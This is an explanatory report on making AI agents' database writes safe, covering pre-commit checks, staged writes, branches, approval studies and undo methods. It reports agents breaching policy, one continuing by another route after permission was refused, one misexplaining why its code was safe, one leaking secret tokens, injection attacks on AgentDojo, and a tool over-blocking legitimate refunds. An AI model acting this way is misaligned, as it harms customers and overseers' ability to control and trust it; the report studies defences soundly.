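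*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses 164 airline and retail tasks from the next version, τ³-bench. The researchers labelled each run for policy breaches, which the benchmark's own score does not record in enough detail.

| Model | Runs with at least one breach | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 of 164 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 of 163 | 93% |

Some breaches may be procedural, such as failing to ask the customer for permission, so these shares don't measure how often the agents wrote wrong data. Both models are also much weaker than the best current ones. Still, the results show that predefined tools don't make an agent follow rules that exist only in its prompt.

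The same study adds a check that an order is eligible before the agent cancels it. A shop can put this check in its `cancel_order` tool, just as the refund function checks the delivery status. The agent then can't cancel an ineligible order, however it interprets the policy. Rules that need judgement, such as whether a customer's excuse is good enough, are harder to move into code.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models on actions that looked reasonable and had the user's approval, but broke company policy because of information the models did not have. The models often violated the policy. They also made mistakes on safe actions, so telling them to be more cautious would probably just block more legitimate work.

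For example, a customer might ask the shop to change the delivery address on an order that the fraud team has put on hold. If the agent's role can't read the fraud table, the agent has no reason to refuse. Letting the agent read the table would expose sensitive records to a model that also reads customers' messages. The shop can avoid both problems by having the address-change operation check for a hold under its own permissions and, if there is one, return only a refusal.

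### No direct comparison on writes

None of these experiments compared agents with direct SQL access to agents with constrained write operations on the same write tasks, and there may be no published test that does. The closest test, *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (Bogliolo, 2026), covers reading. It gave four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 17 customer-service tasks on a sample film-rental database, such as finding overdue rentals and recommending films.

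| Interface | Average score | Runs fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct SQL, with the relevant table definitions in the prompt | 0.666 | 33% |
| Five tools designed for the business's tasks | 0.939 | 85% |
| Four simple tools for searching tables and fetching records | 0.605 | 31% |

The well-designed tools helped every model, and the smallest gained the most. But the simple tools did slightly worse than direct SQL, so limiting an agent to predefined operations does not by itself make it more accurate. With the simple tools, the model still had to combine several results and work out the business rules. An agent that must update the refund total and the ledger through two separate tools faces a similar problem.

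The comparison probably favours the designed tools, because Bogliolo developed the framework behind them and the tasks match what they do. Direct SQL would have had a better chance on a request that none of the five tools covered. Larger models might also narrow the gap, since they write better SQL.

In a fair test of writes, someone would build the operations before seeing the tasks, and some tasks would have no operation that covers them. The test would also run several agents at once and compare the whole database with the intended result. If an agent were asked to refund an order, for example, checking only that order would miss a forgotten ledger entry, a duplicate refund, or a change to someone else's order.

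## Checking a change before it is committed

A team cannot build an operation for every change it will need, and an agent can pass wrong values to the operations that exist. But most databases do not make a change permanent until it is committed, so a program or a person can inspect it first.

### Comparing the row count with the expected number

Suppose the shop sells 48,000 products, and a supplier called Lumo raises its prices by 5 percent. Lumo's new price list has 1,200 lines. An employee asks the agent to update the shop's prices, and the model writes this:

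```sql
UPDATE products SET price = round(price * 1.05, 2)
 WHERE product_id IN
       (SELECT product_id FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Lumo');
```

A filter that requires a WHERE clause would let this statement through, even though it raises all 48,000 prices. The suppliers table has no `product_id` column, so PostgreSQL takes the value from the products table instead, and every product matches itself.

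The tool that runs the SQL can catch this in four steps:

1. Open a transaction with BEGIN.
2. Run the model's statement and read the row count that the database returns.
3. Compare that count with the expected number.
4. COMMIT if they match. Otherwise, ROLLBACK and report both numbers.

Here the database returns 48,000 instead of the expected 1,200, so the transaction rolls back. No customer sees the wrong prices, because other sessions can read only committed changes.

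Ordinary code has to make the comparison. The tool should accept only one statement per call, because the model's text could otherwise include its own COMMIT, much as a query could end the read-only transaction in Anthropic's PostgreSQL server. The expected number must not come from the model's statement. If the agent first runs `SELECT count(*)` with the same faulty condition, it gets 48,000, expects 48,000 and commits. The length of Lumo's price list doesn't depend on that condition, so it can be used to check the change.

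An exact match can be too strict. If the shop has stopped selling one Lumo lamp, the correct count is 1,199. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes a real case in a system that sends marketing messages. One process deleted a row just before another tried to update it. The database library required the update to match 1 row, but it matched 0, so the library aborted the whole run before any message went out. The team rewrote the update to treat zero rows as nothing to do. For the price list, the tool could accept a small shortfall and name the missing products, but reject any excess.

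The count also covers only the table named in the statement, so it leaves out any orders the database deletes along with a customer.

### The right number of rows with the wrong price

Suppose the model selects the right products but multiplies their prices by 1.50 instead of 1.05. Exactly 1,200 rows change, so the tool commits. A 40-euro lamp now costs 60 euros instead of 42.

Comparing totals would catch this. If the 1,200 prices add up to 96,000 euros, they should add up to about 100,800 after the update, but the wrong statement raises the total to 144,000. Other errors barely affect the total. For example, if the agent reads the price list one line out of step, each lamp gets its neighbour's price, and the total hardly changes.

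Finding that error requires the old and new price of each product. PostgreSQL 18 can return both if the UPDATE ends with this line:

```sql
RETURNING product_id, old.price, new.price;
```

A program can then compare the new prices with Lumo's list, line by line. If there is no such list, a person has to look at the difference, and it helps to show them the changed values instead of the SQL. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The faulty UPDATE above is also easy to approve, because it appears to select only Lumo's products.

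### Locks, and statements that commit at once

If the transaction stays open while someone reviews the difference, PostgreSQL keeps every changed row locked. Other sessions can still read the old prices but cannot update those rows. If the shop stores stock levels in the same table, every sale of a Lumo lamp has to wait for the reviewer. If a model reviews the change instead and takes 30 seconds to decide, the rows stay locked for those 30 seconds.

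A job in Pinto's message system blocked itself even without a reviewer. One step held a row lock until it committed, but the next step needed the same row, so the job waited until it timed out. The agent's first fix did not help, and the logs recorded 12 more failures in six minutes.

The shop can avoid long locks by rolling back before the review. The tool runs the statement, keeps the difference, rolls back at once, and saves the proposed prices in a separate `price_changes` table. This is a staged write, a change that people can inspect before it reaches production data. After approval, a fixed statement applies it:

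```sql
UPDATE products p SET price = c.new_price
  FROM price_changes c
 WHERE p.product_id = c.product_id
   AND p.price = c.old_price;
```

The last condition skips any product whose price changed during the review. The count then falls below 1,200, and the tool can roll back and request another review. Rerunning the agent's original UPDATE would be riskier because it might produce prices the reviewer never saw. The agent's role must not be able to edit the staged rows after approval or update prices directly.

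A rollback cannot undo DDL in MySQL or Oracle, and in MySQL a DDL statement also commits any earlier changes in the same transaction. If the agent updates prices and then adds a column, the new prices become permanent before the tool can check them. PostgreSQL can roll back most DDL but cannot run some statements, such as DROP DATABASE, inside a transaction. The tool should reject these statements instead of running them without a transaction.

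### Reviewing on a database branch

The agent can use a branch for schema changes or changes with many steps. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated database state that starts from another state and can change independently, while sharing as much unchanged data as possible. The agent gets a login for the branch only. When the agent has finished, a program compares the branch with its starting point, a person reviews the differences, and somebody with a different login merges them into production. Work on the branch does not lock production rows, and even a dropped table affects only the branch.

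The production database keeps changing while a branch waits for review. If the agent creates the branch on Monday and the reviewer approves it on Wednesday, a shop may have sold 300 lamps in between. Copying the whole products table back would overwrite the current stock levels with Monday's. The merge should therefore include only the values the agent changed, and stop if somebody has changed the same values in production. Even then, the merge can break a rule that covers several rows, such as a limit of five students per instructor.

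*Zeta-Lite* (2026), a prototype database that runs in a web browser, can rebase a branch, which means moving its starting point to the latest state of the main database. An approval given before the rebase may no longer be valid, because the agent's changes now apply to different data.

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents on Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting service, created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. Current products struggle with the most demanding uses. In *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), Neon completed 3 percent of a 1,000-step search through alternative database states because it limits the number of simultaneous branches. DoltgreSQL, another database with branches, completed 17 percent in two hours because reads slowed down as branches accumulated. These limits hardly matter for a price update, which needs one branch.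 Drift matters more, but *BranchBench* does not measure it because its tests have no other users on the database.

### Holding emails and payments

Rolling back a transaction cannot recall an email that has already been sent. Suppose the agent also has to email customers about the new price of a lamp they saved. The shop can put these emails in an outbox, a table of messages waiting to go out, in the same transaction as the price update. A separate program sends the emails only after the transaction commits, so a rollback discards them before they are sent.

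Payments also need an idempotency key, like the one in the refund function, because the sending program could crash after the payment service pays the customer but before recording the payment.

In one case in Pinto's study, the system committed its message queue before a later step had applied the usual checks. If that step failed, another process could still send the leftover messages, perhaps twice to the same customer. The team fixed this with a savepoint, a marker inside a transaction that a program can roll back to without losing earlier work. Later, the agent wrote a retry that rolled back the whole transaction, which also discarded uncommitted work from an earlier step. The agent had wrongly explained in a comment why this was safe. A savepoint fixed this problem too.

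### Cordon, Agentic Transaction and Kairos

Three research prototypes extend these checks from single statements to an agent's wider work.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent's file changes go into a shadow copy that only the agent can see, and its messages go into an outbox. Cordon also records which results led to which later actions. Before committing, it checks the whole sequence against a set of rules. Under one rule, text derived from a secret may not go to an unauthorised recipient, even if the agent has summarised it first. Another rule limits how many files a task may delete, similar to a row-count check.

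Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, divide a data-analysis task into short cycles. In each cycle, the agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result. The system keeps only validated updates, and removes failed attempts from both the workspace and the agent's memory. Validation looks for execution errors, asks a model to review the work, and measures how strongly the evidence supports the code. For the last check, a small separate model computes a confidence score from the probability *p* of each of the *n* tokens in a piece of code:

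```
confidence = exp((log p1 + ... + log pn) / n)
```

The model scores the proposed change with and without the evidence in its input. If Lumo's letter hardly raised the score for `price * 1.50`, the number probably did not come from the letter, and the agent would have to try again. This check is meant to catch errors that a row count misses, though a model that misread the letter could still give the wrong number a high score.

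*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the check outside the agent. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and Kairos intercepts its file operations and network requests, including those from scripts the agent has written. Kairos releases an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient's address, come from a source that a policy lists as trusted. It holds most other actions while the agent continues with a placeholder result. A language model or a person reviews what the agent does next, then decides whether to release the held actions.

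| | Cordon | Agentic Transaction | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 45 workflows, each with a built-in risk | 104 data-analysis tasks | AgentDojo, with 629 injection cases and 97 ordinary tasks |
| Result without the prototype | 45 risky actions took effect | Score of 64.0 with Claude Code | 47.0% of attacks succeeded |
| Result with the prototype | None took effect | Score of 74.6 with the same model | 2.7% of attacks succeeded |
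| Effect on ordinary work | 90.0% correct on τ-bench, against 87.5% without it | 22.8 coding steps per task, against 9.4 | 85.1% of tasks completed, against 82.7% without it |

Cordon's perfect score is partly due to the test's design, because Chen and colleagues wrote the 45 workflows themselves. They also built their own versions of the existing defences they compared it with, which stopped 14 of the risky actions, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Tasks took 31 seconds on average with Cordon, including waits for approval, and 26 seconds without it, but these requests were all approved automatically, and a person reading 1,200 prices would need much longer.

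Sun and colleagues have good evidence that discarding failed work helps. On one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when failed attempts stayed in the agent's memory and workspace. But the benchmark consists of analytical questions, so it does not show whether validation would stop a wrong update to live data.

Much of Kairos's usefulness comes from holding actions instead of refusing them. When Hempel and colleagues made it refuse everything the policy could not approve, the agent completed only 42.7 percent of ordinary tasks. Holding an action still causes problems if later steps need its result. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks with injected instructions, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90 percent of their success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62 percent.

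None of these tests included a production database with other users writing to it. Cordon can roll back only changes that pass through it, so it could not undo a database change made by an unsupported plugin. Kairos ran on AgentDojo through an adapter for simulated tools, not at the edge of a virtual machine. It normally decides what to hold partly from the type of web request, but a PostgreSQL connection does not use web requests. An agent also needs the real row count from an UPDATE, so a placeholder would not be enough. A company would probably have to add checks inside the database tool, where the count and the changed values are available.

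### How often people approve, and what they catch

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To measure how well people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

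Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the dangerous command they were shown. The share they caught fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why the classifier would replace most prompts by default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own data. Still, the detection rate is so low that the shop should not rely on someone clicking "approve" on each statement. The low rate also supports Microsoft's objection to having people review every query.

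*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people without a software background supervised an assistant better, but still weakly. Participants oversaw the assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action saw 238 of these unrequested actions in total and allowed 96 of them, or 40.3 percent. Twelve of the 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. Nothing real was at stake, and the participants may have thought some of the extra actions were helpful.

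One possible remedy is to ask less often, but fewer prompts did not lead to more careful decisions in Yan's study. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer who gets five requests a day and reads them all, and another who gets five hundred and approves them by habit. In Yan's study, another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending and deleting. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The two groups' approval rates are not strictly comparable, because this group saw prompts only where their own rules called for them.

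What reviewers see may matter as much as how often they are asked to review. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users may reject some plans because they prefer a different approach, not because the plan is wrong, but the rejections suggest that people think about plans. For the price update, the shop could ask for one decision after a program has checked the count and the new prices. The reviewer would see the number of products, the old and new totals, and the largest changes, and could concentrate on whether the request makes sense. None of these studies tested whether people find wrong values more often in a display like this. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

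A rejection also has to be binding. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interviewee refused several permission requests, but the agent continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. If the shop's reviewer rejects the staged prices, the agent should have no other way to write them.

### When the agent cannot see enough

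Checks before commit can stop a bad change, but they don't help the agent work out the right change. Pinto followed Claude Code through eight database incidents over ten days at a large technology company. The agent could read the code and some logs but could not query the production database. When it needed data, it wrote the SQL, and a person ran the query through a read-only connection.

Five of the eight incidents depended on several processes using the database at once. In all five, the agent started with a wrong explanation and lacked access to information that would have helped. In four of them, it also made a reasoning error, such as overlooking a setting in the code repository. The other three did not depend on simultaneous processes, and in those the agent had all the access it needed.

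In one incident, the agent needed to know which process held a lock. It could not look this up directly, so it wrote a small program to read the database's list of locks, and the team had to release that program to production. In another, the logging software had cut off the error message before the part that identified the processes blocking each other. The full message was in the database server's own log, which the agent could not read. The team could often rule out a wrong explanation only by releasing a fix and watching what happened, and each release took about 12 minutes to go through the company's pipeline.

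Pinto proposes a safe query layer, a read-only and audited service through which the agent can look up locks, running statements and individual rows. A recorder would keep details of locks that disappear within seconds, and dry runs would let the agent test an idea before anyone releases it. One suggestion is to use EXPLAIN, a PostgreSQL command that shows how the database would run a statement and estimates how many rows it would process. A tool that offers EXPLAIN has to block its ANALYZE option, which runs the statement, even if it is an UPDATE. A dry run on a copy of the database with little traffic cannot reproduce problems that appear only when many processes are writing at once.

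The study covers only one system. Pinto worked for the company, directed the agent and classified the incidents alone. An open-weights DeepSeek model handled about 79 percent of the model calls and Claude Opus about 17 percent, so a stronger model might have avoided some of the reasoning errors. Nobody repeated the incidents with better access to test whether the agent would have found the causes sooner.

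The findings are still a reason to treat read and write permissions separately. An agent that can see locks and row counts but cannot change anything can check its explanation without putting data at risk. Access to individual rows needs more care, because they may contain customers' private details or injected instructions. In many of the incidents in Pinto's study, seeing the current locks or the full error message would have helped without exposing customer records.

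## Undoing a change after it is committed

Some wrong changes pass every check, and a transaction can't be rolled back after COMMIT. To undo such a change, the shop needs a record of the old data and a way to restore it without destroying the work people have done since.

### Six recovery methods

Each of these methods depends on something the shop set up before the mistake.

| Method | What the shop must record beforehand | Who may restore | How long it works | What it cannot recover |
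|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion | A mark on the deleted row, which stays in the table | Anyone who may clear the mark | Until a cleanup job removes marked rows | Overwritten values, or rows that a real DELETE removed |
| Delayed deletion | The whole table or disk, kept until a deadline | Whoever may cancel the deletion | A fixed period, such as 480 seconds for a dropped table in ClickHouse | Anything after the deadline, or changes to single rows |
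| History table | The old version of every row that anyone changes | Someone who may read the history and write to the live table | As long as the shop keeps the history | Changes made before the history began |
| Saved prior values | The old and new values from one operation | Whoever may run that operation's undo | Until the tool discards the values | Changes made by any other route |
| Point-in-time recovery | A backup and the complete log since then | An operator with access to the server and the backup | As far back as the backups and logs reach | Good changes made after the chosen moment |
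| Compensating action | A procedure for offsetting the change, and details such as the amount | Someone with authority to take the new action | Depends on the other party, such as a bank | The original state |

Soft deletion marks a row as deleted instead of removing it, so the agent's role doesn't need the DELETE privilege, only permission to update the column that holds the mark. But every query has to skip marked rows, and a restored row can conflict with a newer one. For example, if a shop's database requires unique email addresses, and a customer closes her account and opens another with the same address, the shop can't restore the old account.

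A trigger usually fills a history table, so the table also records changes that employees make. The agent's role must not be able to edit the history table. PostgreSQL does not run row-level triggers when someone empties a table with TRUNCATE, so those triggers miss the deletion. When a customer asks the shop to erase her address, the shop must also erase it from the history.

Saving prior values takes less work because only one tool has to do it. Point-in-time recovery can undo the most kinds of changes, including dropped tables, but it returns the whole database to the same moment.

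### Undoing 1,200 prices after staff have corrected 90

Suppose the faulty price rise for Lumo's 1,200 products is committed at 10:00, so a 40-euro lamp costs 60 euros instead of 42. Staff start correcting prices by hand, beginning with the best sellers. By 10:20 they have corrected 90, and somebody decides to undo the rest.

An operator could restore the whole database to 9:59. This would remove the wrong prices, but also the 90 corrections and every order placed since. Writing back all 1,200 old prices would keep the orders but still erase the corrections. A lamp that an employee had just set to 42 euros would go back to 40.

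A conditional inverse writes back an old price only where the agent's price is still in place. If the shop staged the change, its `price_changes` table already holds both prices for each product:

```sql
WITH undone AS (
  UPDATE products p SET price = c.old_price
    FROM price_changes c
   WHERE p.product_id = c.product_id
     AND p.price = c.new_price
  RETURNING p.product_id)
SELECT product_id FROM price_changes
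 WHERE product_id NOT IN (SELECT product_id FROM undone);
```

The statement restores 1,110 prices and returns the other 90 products for a person to check.

| Undo at 10:20 | Staff corrections kept | Orders since 10:00 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole database to 9:59 | 0 of 90 | No |
| Write back all 1,200 old prices | 0 of 90 | Yes |
| Write back only where the agent's price remains | 90 of 90 | Yes |

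The shop also needs the list of 90 to apply Lumo's 5 percent rise, which is still due. If the shop applied the rise to all 1,200 products, the corrected lamp would go from 42 to 44.10 euros.

The condition compares values, so it can't detect that an employee looked at a price of 60 euros and decided to keep it. The undo would then overwrite her decision. A version number that increases with every save would help if she had saved the product again, but not if she had only looked at it.

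If the shop saved no old prices, an operator can restore two copies of the database on a separate server, one from just before 10:00 and one from just after. Comparing them gives the old and new price of each product, and the operator can then use that list to run the same conditional statement on the live database. This is slower, but it avoids overwriting the live database with a backup.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, used SQLite to test undoing an update after somebody else may have written to the database. Their tool committed each update before returning, so a later ROLLBACK had no open transaction to undo. A conditional reverse update restored the old value if nobody else had changed the row, even when somebody had changed a different row. If somebody had changed the same row, the reverse update matched no rows and left the newer value in place.

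Dropping a table that the agent had created could hide data loss. If another writer had added a row to the table in the meantime, the drop erased that row too, but the database still matched its state before the agent started. A test that checked only for that match would have counted this as a successful recovery.

Their tests on text files gave similar results. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit every time. A merge that compared the saved, edited and current versions removed the agent's change and kept a later edit to another paragraph, but left the file unchanged when both edits affected the same line. The tests were small, with two to four texts per scenario, and none had anyone writing during the recovery.

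### Sagas and compensating actions

Restoring the prices does not refund the customer who paid 60 euros for a lamp at 10:05. Her order correctly records what happened, so the shop should keep it and, as a compensating action, refund her the 18 euros she overpaid.

Researchers usually trace the idea to Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*. Their problem was transactions that run for hours and make others wait for the same data. A saga divides such a transaction into short steps, T1 to Tn, and commits each one immediately. Each step, except sometimes the last, has a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

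```
T1, T2, ..., Tn                  every step succeeds
T1, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1     the saga stops after step j
```

Because other transactions run between the steps, a compensation can't just write back the old value. Garcia-Molina and Salem use the example of a flight reservation. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, the saga adds one, and other customers then make five more. The compensation has to subtract one from 86. Writing back the original 80 would lose the other customers' five reservations.

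The compensating code also has to be available after a crash. A database can undo an unfinished transaction from its log, but the log contains no instructions for cancelling a reservation. One solution is to store the compensating code in the database before committing the step it would undo.

A saga compensates for a sequence of steps that stopped partway. With an agent, every step may succeed before somebody discovers that the sequence should never have run. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) covers this case, in which the database had no reason to reject a transaction but outside facts later show that it was wrong. The paper's method leaves later transactions in place, even those that relied on the mistaken one.

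In one example, a customer returns goods after the sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put her on a mailing list. The company needs a policy on whether to cancel the order, whether to remove her from the list, and whether to offer a refund or store credit. Reversing the sale leaves the database in a consistent state, but not necessarily the one it would have reached without the sale.

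Korth and colleagues also require a compensation to finish once it has started. The shop can't always guarantee this outside its own database. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop may be unable to charge her card again because she has cancelled it.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that once an agent has taken an action that needs compensation, no amount of planning can avoid the extra work. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but it supports the useful advice to give tools an undo operation and put off irreversible steps. They also tested how an agent should react when a user changes the request midway. Returning to the earliest conflicting action discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for undoing everything and restarting, and quality was about the same. The tools were simulated, so the results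 don't show how often compensation fails in a live system.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a mechanism for undoing external effects, such as payments.

### CoAgent prepares the inverse before the write

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, build the undo into each tool. CoAgent lets several agents work on the same live system at once, and it sometimes has to reverse their writes and reapply them in a different order. Each tool that writes therefore has three parts. For the price update, they might look like this:

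```
prepare:  save the current price of each of the 1,200 products
execute:  update the prices
reverse:  write the saved prices back
```

The tool has to save the old data before a write, because the write can destroy the information needed to reverse it. Lyu and colleagues give the example of DROP DATABASE, which nothing can reverse unless the tool copied the database's structure and rows beforehand. A price update can lose information too. If an agent halves prices and rounds to the cent, 2.99 and 3.00 euros both become 1.50, and no calculation can recover the original prices from the new ones.

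CoAgent runs the prepare step immediately before the write, because an older copy might miss a recent change. In a database, it is safer to save the old values and update the rows in one transaction, with the rows locked, so that nobody can change them in between.

CoAgent deletes the saved data when the agent's session commits, because its purpose is to coordinate agents that are still working. The shop needs to keep its copy much longer, since it may find the wrong prices hours after the agent has finished. CoAgent also assumes all writes go through its tools. It can reverse and reapply another agent's later write, but it has no record of a correction an employee makes in the shop's admin page. The shop's reverse step therefore still needs the condition on the current price.

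Some operations, such as sending an external email or making a payment, cannot be undone. CoAgent labels the tools that perform them unrecoverable and holds their calls until every agent earlier in its fixed order has committed. This stops an agent from sending an email based on work that CoAgent may still reverse, but not one based on an agent's mistake.

In one test, CoAgent started with no tools and had a separate agent build them as needed for 71 tasks on Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of servers. That agent built 12 write tools, each with a reverse step. This is encouraging, but many Kubernetes changes are easy to reverse, for example by restoring the old number of running copies. The test is weak evidence about business data, where a change may already have affected a customer.

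*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs each tool call and runs a matching compensation after a failure. If it can't find one, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This default is dangerous because if a developer forgets to register a compensation for `refund_order`, the recovery leaves the refund in place.

### POLAR searches for an inverse at run time

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check whether an inverse exists just before a call runs. People first write a list of which tools can undo which others, and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches the list for a sequence that would reverse it, compares the conditions with the current data, and gives the sequence a score between 0 and 1:

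```
score of a compensating step = confidence × (1 − loss)
score of a sequence          = lowest score of any step
```

If the list's author is 95 percent confident that one tool offsets another and sets the loss at 0.10, the step scores 0.855. POLAR blocks calls that score below 0.80, and an irreversible step scores zero.

Unlike CoAgent's prepare step, this search does not make an undo possible. POLAR never runs the inverse or tests whether it would work, and Kang and colleagues describe the result as "not proof that recovery will succeed". If the list omits a side effect, POLAR may approve a call that nobody can fully undo.

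POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of six models and three τ²-bench domains (airline, retail and telecom). Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18, but the two strongest did worse.

The improvement may have little to do with reversibility. In one version of the airline test, the list contained no usable inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same series of tests. Weaker agents probably make so many wrong changes that doing nothing often scores better. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown POLAR to be better than refusing every change.

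In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations because the list treats them as having external effects, although customers legitimately ask for all three. With the model gpt-oss-120B, the average retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A shop that used the same rule would probably block `refund_order`, the operation its support agent needs most.

### The Reversibility Classes study

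In a November 2026 study, Waghmare and Sufi propose a common vocabulary for describing how well a company can undo a tool call. The last column gives examples from the shop.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Look up order 4127 |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration is possible | Act, then notify | Edit an internal note, with the old text saved |
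| R2, compensable | A known action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Book a courier that the shop can cancel for 5 euros |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Change a role's permissions |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or offset the effect | Never act alone | Email a customer |

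A committed change can be exactly undone only if there is a complete record of the old state, the agent or user already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The shop therefore could not exactly restore the Lumo prices once a customer had loaded the page, even if every row in the table matched its old value.

A call's class can depend on its arguments, and a call that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. The registry has to classify a tool that accepts any SQL update by the worst update the tool could run, so it lists SQLite's general write tool as R4. A company can lower that class if it confirms before each call that it has saved the old state. A tool that changes only prices is much easier to classify because the developer knows in advance which values to save.

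The registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and labels 333 as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4, where a higher number means harder to undo. These are draft labels, written with AI help, and a review of 150 tools gives little reason to trust them. The only reviewer, a coauthor named Sufi, rated 148 of the tools, 139 of them by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were higher. Sufi agreed with only one of the 31 R1 labels. Wrong labels would matter most in R1, because an agent may perform those writes without asking.

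Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often different policies would have required approval. The table covers the 1,209 runs without an injected instruction and 29 successful attacks that they could link to a particular action.

| Policy | Requests in ordinary runs | Attack actions that triggered a request |
|---|---|---|
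| Ask only before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Reversibility classes, with tracking of what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| The same, with saved copies of files | 1,903 | 29 of 29 |

The reversibility policy did not reduce approval requests. In the airline, retail and telecom runs, which are closest to the shop's work, it required approval exactly as often as a rule that covers every write, apparently because none of those writes counted as restorable. The 11 additional attack actions it flagged all came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, which is unrelated to whether the shop can undo a database change.

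Saving copies of files removed one request from the ordinary runs and 14 from the runs with injected instructions. The simulated copies would have restored all of these files, so the direct damage would have been small. But a person would have lost 14 chances to notice that something was trying to manipulate the agent.

### Undo as a substitute for narrow permissions

If the shop could undo any change, it could let agents write freely and correct their mistakes afterwards. Kaya and colleagues' trials provide some evidence for this approach, since Cassandra's automatic snapshots saved data that its broad permission categories could not protect. For internal data that staff check every day, a tested way to undo changes is probably more useful than another approval prompt.

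Undoing a committed change does not reverse a disclosure. In the Supabase scenario, the agent copied secret access tokens into a support ticket. Deleting the message would restore the table, but the attacker would still have the tokens, and the company would have to replace them and find out how the attacker had used them. If the agent's role had not been able to read the table of tokens, the agent could not have leaked them. Undoing a database change also does not reverse the effects of messages already sent to customers. If the agent tells 400 customers that their orders are cancelled, the shop can send a correction, but some of them may already have bought the item elsewhere.

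Undo also depends on someone finding the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a table on Friday evening, a 48-hour recovery window ends before anyone is back at work on Monday. Wrong values can go unnoticed for much longer than missing tables, and the longer they do, the less a conditional inverse can restore automatically. If staff had changed 1,000 of the 1,200 Lumo prices for ordinary reasons before anyone noticed the error, the inverse would restore 200 and leave 1,000 to check by hand.

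The recovery data also needs protection from the agent. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the deletion also removed the customer's access to recent backups. An agent with broad permissions could empty `price_changes`, edit the history table or cancel a deletion delay. A reliable undo therefore requires narrow permissions for at least these records.

Least privilege can make a change harder for the agent to undo. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a change is restorable only if the agent or user already has authority to write the old state back. The shop's refund agent can raise a refund total but not lower it, so it cannot reverse its own mistake. Letting it lower the total would also let it hide earlier refunds. The shop should instead have an employee run the undo under a separate login, even though the agent then has to wait.

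Where the shop has tested that it can undo a change, it could reasonably relax the approval rule while keeping the agent's permission narrow. For example, it might let an agent change Lumo's prices without asking, provided that the tool saves the old prices and staff check the new ones against the supplier's list the same day. The agent would still have no permission to change customers' bank details.
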